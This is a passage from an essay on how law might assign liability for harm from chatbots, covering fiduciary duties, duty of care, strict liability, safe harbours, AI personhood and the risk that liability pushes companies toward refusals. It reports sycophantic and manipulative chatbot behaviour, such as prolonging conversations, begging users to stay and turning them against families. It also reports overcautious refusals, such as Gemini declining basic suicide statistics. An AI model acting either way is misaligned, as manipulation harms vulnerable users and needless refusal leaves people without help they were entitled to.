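### Why the old legal categories fit badly

The law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientists Peter Henderson and Tatsunori Hashimoto examined in 2023 how American law would treat harmful text from a model. They considered defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death, and found obstacles to liability in each. Much of the difficulty arises because liability for harmful words usually depends on what the speaker knew or intended. A model has no state of mind that a court would recognise, and the people who built it never saw the harmful text. Product liability does not depend on intention, but it developed for objects and has generally excluded ideas.

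Lemley and his co-authors also argued that whether a firm is liable may depend on technical details, such as how closely a reply follows its sources. Courts could therefore discourage safety work by accident if they held a firm liable because it had adjusted its model to be safer, while a firm that adjusted nothing kept its immunity. They did not conclude that AI companies should be immune, and judges have since let several design and negligence claims proceed. But those claims treat the manipulation as a design defect or negligence, and scholars have proposed ways to address it more directly.

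### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to put another person's interests first, such as a trustee or a lawyer. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that collect sensitive personal information as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. He argued that limits on how these companies use information could survive a free speech challenge in the United States, because the law there has long placed similar limits on what doctors and lawyers may do with what patients and clients tell them.

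Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, applies the idea to chatbots but gives a different reason for the duty. He argues that a company takes on an adviser's duties when it designs a chatbot to behave like an adviser. Such a chatbot would have to disclose conflicts of interest, for instance if a user asked about business loans and payday lenders had funded the platform. It could not prolong conversations if that harmed the user's mental health. Erickson responds to the objection that a tool cannot be loyal by arguing that the duty can fall on the companies that design and offer it.

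A duty of loyalty suits unintended manipulation well, because a fiduciary can breach it without meaning any harm. In the English case *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor used information he gained while acting for a family trust to profit from a share deal. He acted honestly and the trust gained too, but he had to give up his profit, less an allowance for his work. Under a similar rule, an app company might have to hand over what it earned by exploiting users' confidences, even if none of them could prove an injury. The man in the invented case would get little, but a claim on behalf of a million subscribers could be worth a great deal.

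Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known critique of Balkin's idea in 2019, with social media companies in mind. The directors of a typical American company already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. A doctor may sometimes be tempted to recommend an unnecessary operation, but a company that sells its users' attention has a constant conflict of interest. A weak duty of loyalty would change little, while a strong one would forbid the business model, which Khan and Pozen would prefer legislators to confront directly. They also feared that companies would gain the respectable title of fiduciary while avoiding tougher reforms.

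Directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a clear statutory duty to users would take priority over profit. The objection about the business model is harder to answer. A company that charges a subscription for its chatbot has less of a conflict than one that relies on advertising, but it still earns more from users who cannot bring themselves to leave. Erickson hopes that companies loyal to their users will be trusted more in the long run. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, people trusted the sycophantic models more, which gives some reason for doubt.

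A loyal chatbot also has to let users make their own choices. Erickson thinks a chatbot could answer a question about vaping while mentioning the risks. A good lawyer gives unwelcome advice and then lets the client decide. By that standard, the man's chatbot should have warned him about the danger of relapse and left the decision to him.

### A duty of care and strict liability

A statutory duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps against particular harms. Judges can already recognise such a duty in negligence, but a legislature can establish it in advance and let a regulator enforce it before anyone is hurt. For unintended manipulation, the duty might require a company to test each version for sycophancy over long conversations, check how the model uses its memory, and act on complaints. Voinea and colleagues' argument supports a duty of this kind, because it would require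 companies to deal only with harms they can foresee.

It is hard to decide how much care is reasonable. Trained annotators in the hidden-aims study often disagreed about how manipulative a conversation was, so a regulator's order to prevent manipulation would be a vague instruction about what a company's product may say. The company might respond by producing reassuring documents, or by removing anything that could cause trouble. A duty to test, keep records and repair known faults would be narrower and easier to enforce, but it would miss some manipulation that nobody had thought to test for.

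Under strict liability, nobody has to prove that the company was careless, and this answers Matthias's worry most directly, at least for compensation. The company can also spread the cost among its customers through its prices or buy insurance, which a man with bipolar disorder cannot easily do for himself.

It doesn't remove the two hardest questions, which are what counts as a defect and whether the defect caused the injury. If courts answered them too generously to users, a company could have to pay whenever a user's illness got worse after a long conversation. It would then have a strong financial reason to avoid ill people.

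### Protection for firms that meet a standard

Some bills in Congress and the states would instead protect companies that meet a safety standard from certain lawsuits. A company would know what it had to do, and the protection might persuade it to accept outside testing it would otherwise resist. Small firms might also find insurance more easily.

Immunity for companies that pass an official test could cover faults that the test doesn't measure. OpenAI's tests before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, did not measure sycophancy, and an official test could have the same omission. Standards also take time to write, while companies replace their models every few months.

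Combining protection for companies with compensation for the injured could reduce the unfairness. The United States did this for childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market. A small tax on each dose supports a fund from which people with certain injuries can claim, and manufacturers have considerable protection from lawsuits. But the programme relies on a table of recognised injuries and the periods within which they appear, and nobody could yet write a comparable table for chatbot conversations.

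### Making the AI itself responsible

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person that this debate often confuses. The law recognises human beings as persons because of what they are, but it creates companies as persons because doing so is a convenient way to organise people's rights and debts. Even when a country makes a river a legal person, the person is, strictly speaking, an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river.

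Only the second kind of personhood would help the injured man. A chatbot could in principle have its own fund and insurance policy and be sued like a company. But its makers would decide how much money to put in the fund, and when it ran out they could say that the chatbot was liable and they were not. Victims of a bankrupt app company are already in roughly that position. Legislators could get the same benefit without creating a new legal person by requiring the company to carry insurance.

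It is also unclear what punishing a chatbot would achieve. Johnson describes Thomas Hellström's argument that assigning responsibility to robots will become more reasonable as they learn to respond to praise and blame. A chatbot does respond to disapproval in a sense, because thumbs-down ratings can change how the next version behaves. But that happens only if the company chooses to use the ratings in training, which puts the responsibility back on the company.

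### Whether liability would make chatbots refuse people in distress

The most serious objection to broad liability is that it might hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year a chatbot's conversations prevent 50 suicides and cause 10. If the company must pay $5 million for each death it causes, it owes $50 million, but it receives only subscription fees for the 50 deaths it prevents. If conversations with suicidal users bring in less than $50 million, the company would save money by refusing to have them, and 40 more people would die.

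The law makes this worse, because a company can usually rely on *Nally* if its chatbot declines to talk and gives a telephone number, but may be sued for what the chatbot writes if it gives help and does it badly.

Some evidence suggests that companies react in this way. When Congress exposed websites to more liability for sex trafficking in 2018, Craigslist closed all its American personal advertisements, including the harmless ones. In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems. He also announced that the company planned to relax the restrictions. Publicity and genuine concern may have influenced OpenAI as much as the threat of damages.

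Refusals also happen when there is little danger. In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, putting each question to each chatbot 100 times. Google's Gemini often declined to answer directly even when asked for basic statistics. Some participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* objected to platforms' interventions as well as their failures, and one spoke of looking for another platform. A refusal may therefore lead someone to switch to a less careful product.

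The evidence that chatbots help distressed people is promising but limited. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems four weeks' access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Symptoms of depression fell by about half among users with that diagnosis, a much larger improvement than in the group that had to wait for access. But the researchers had designed Therabot for treatment and supervised its conversations, so the trial is weak evidence about companion apps whose chatbots play a loving partner. In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide, though they could not know what would have happened without it.

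No known study has measured whether distressed people fare better or worse after chatbot companies face more liability. The objection that liability would lead companies to withhold useful help is plausible enough that legislators should take it seriously. But a company can stop its characters from begging users to stay, or from turning users against their families, without refusing to talk to anyone, so liability for these practices carries little risk of that. The risk is much greater if a company can be liable for any death that follows a conversation about suicide.

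A chatbot can also gently suggest help while continuing the conversation, rather than saying yes to everything or ending it. The mental health workers in the tests by Peart and colleagues sometimes accepted this as enough. Courts and legislators could reduce companies' legal risk from such responses by borrowing from the "Good Samaritan" laws that protect people who give emergency aid. A company that followed a clinically tested procedure would not be liable for an ordinary mistake in a crisis conversation. It would remain liable if it had ignored known failures or had trained the chatbot in ways that made the user more dependent.
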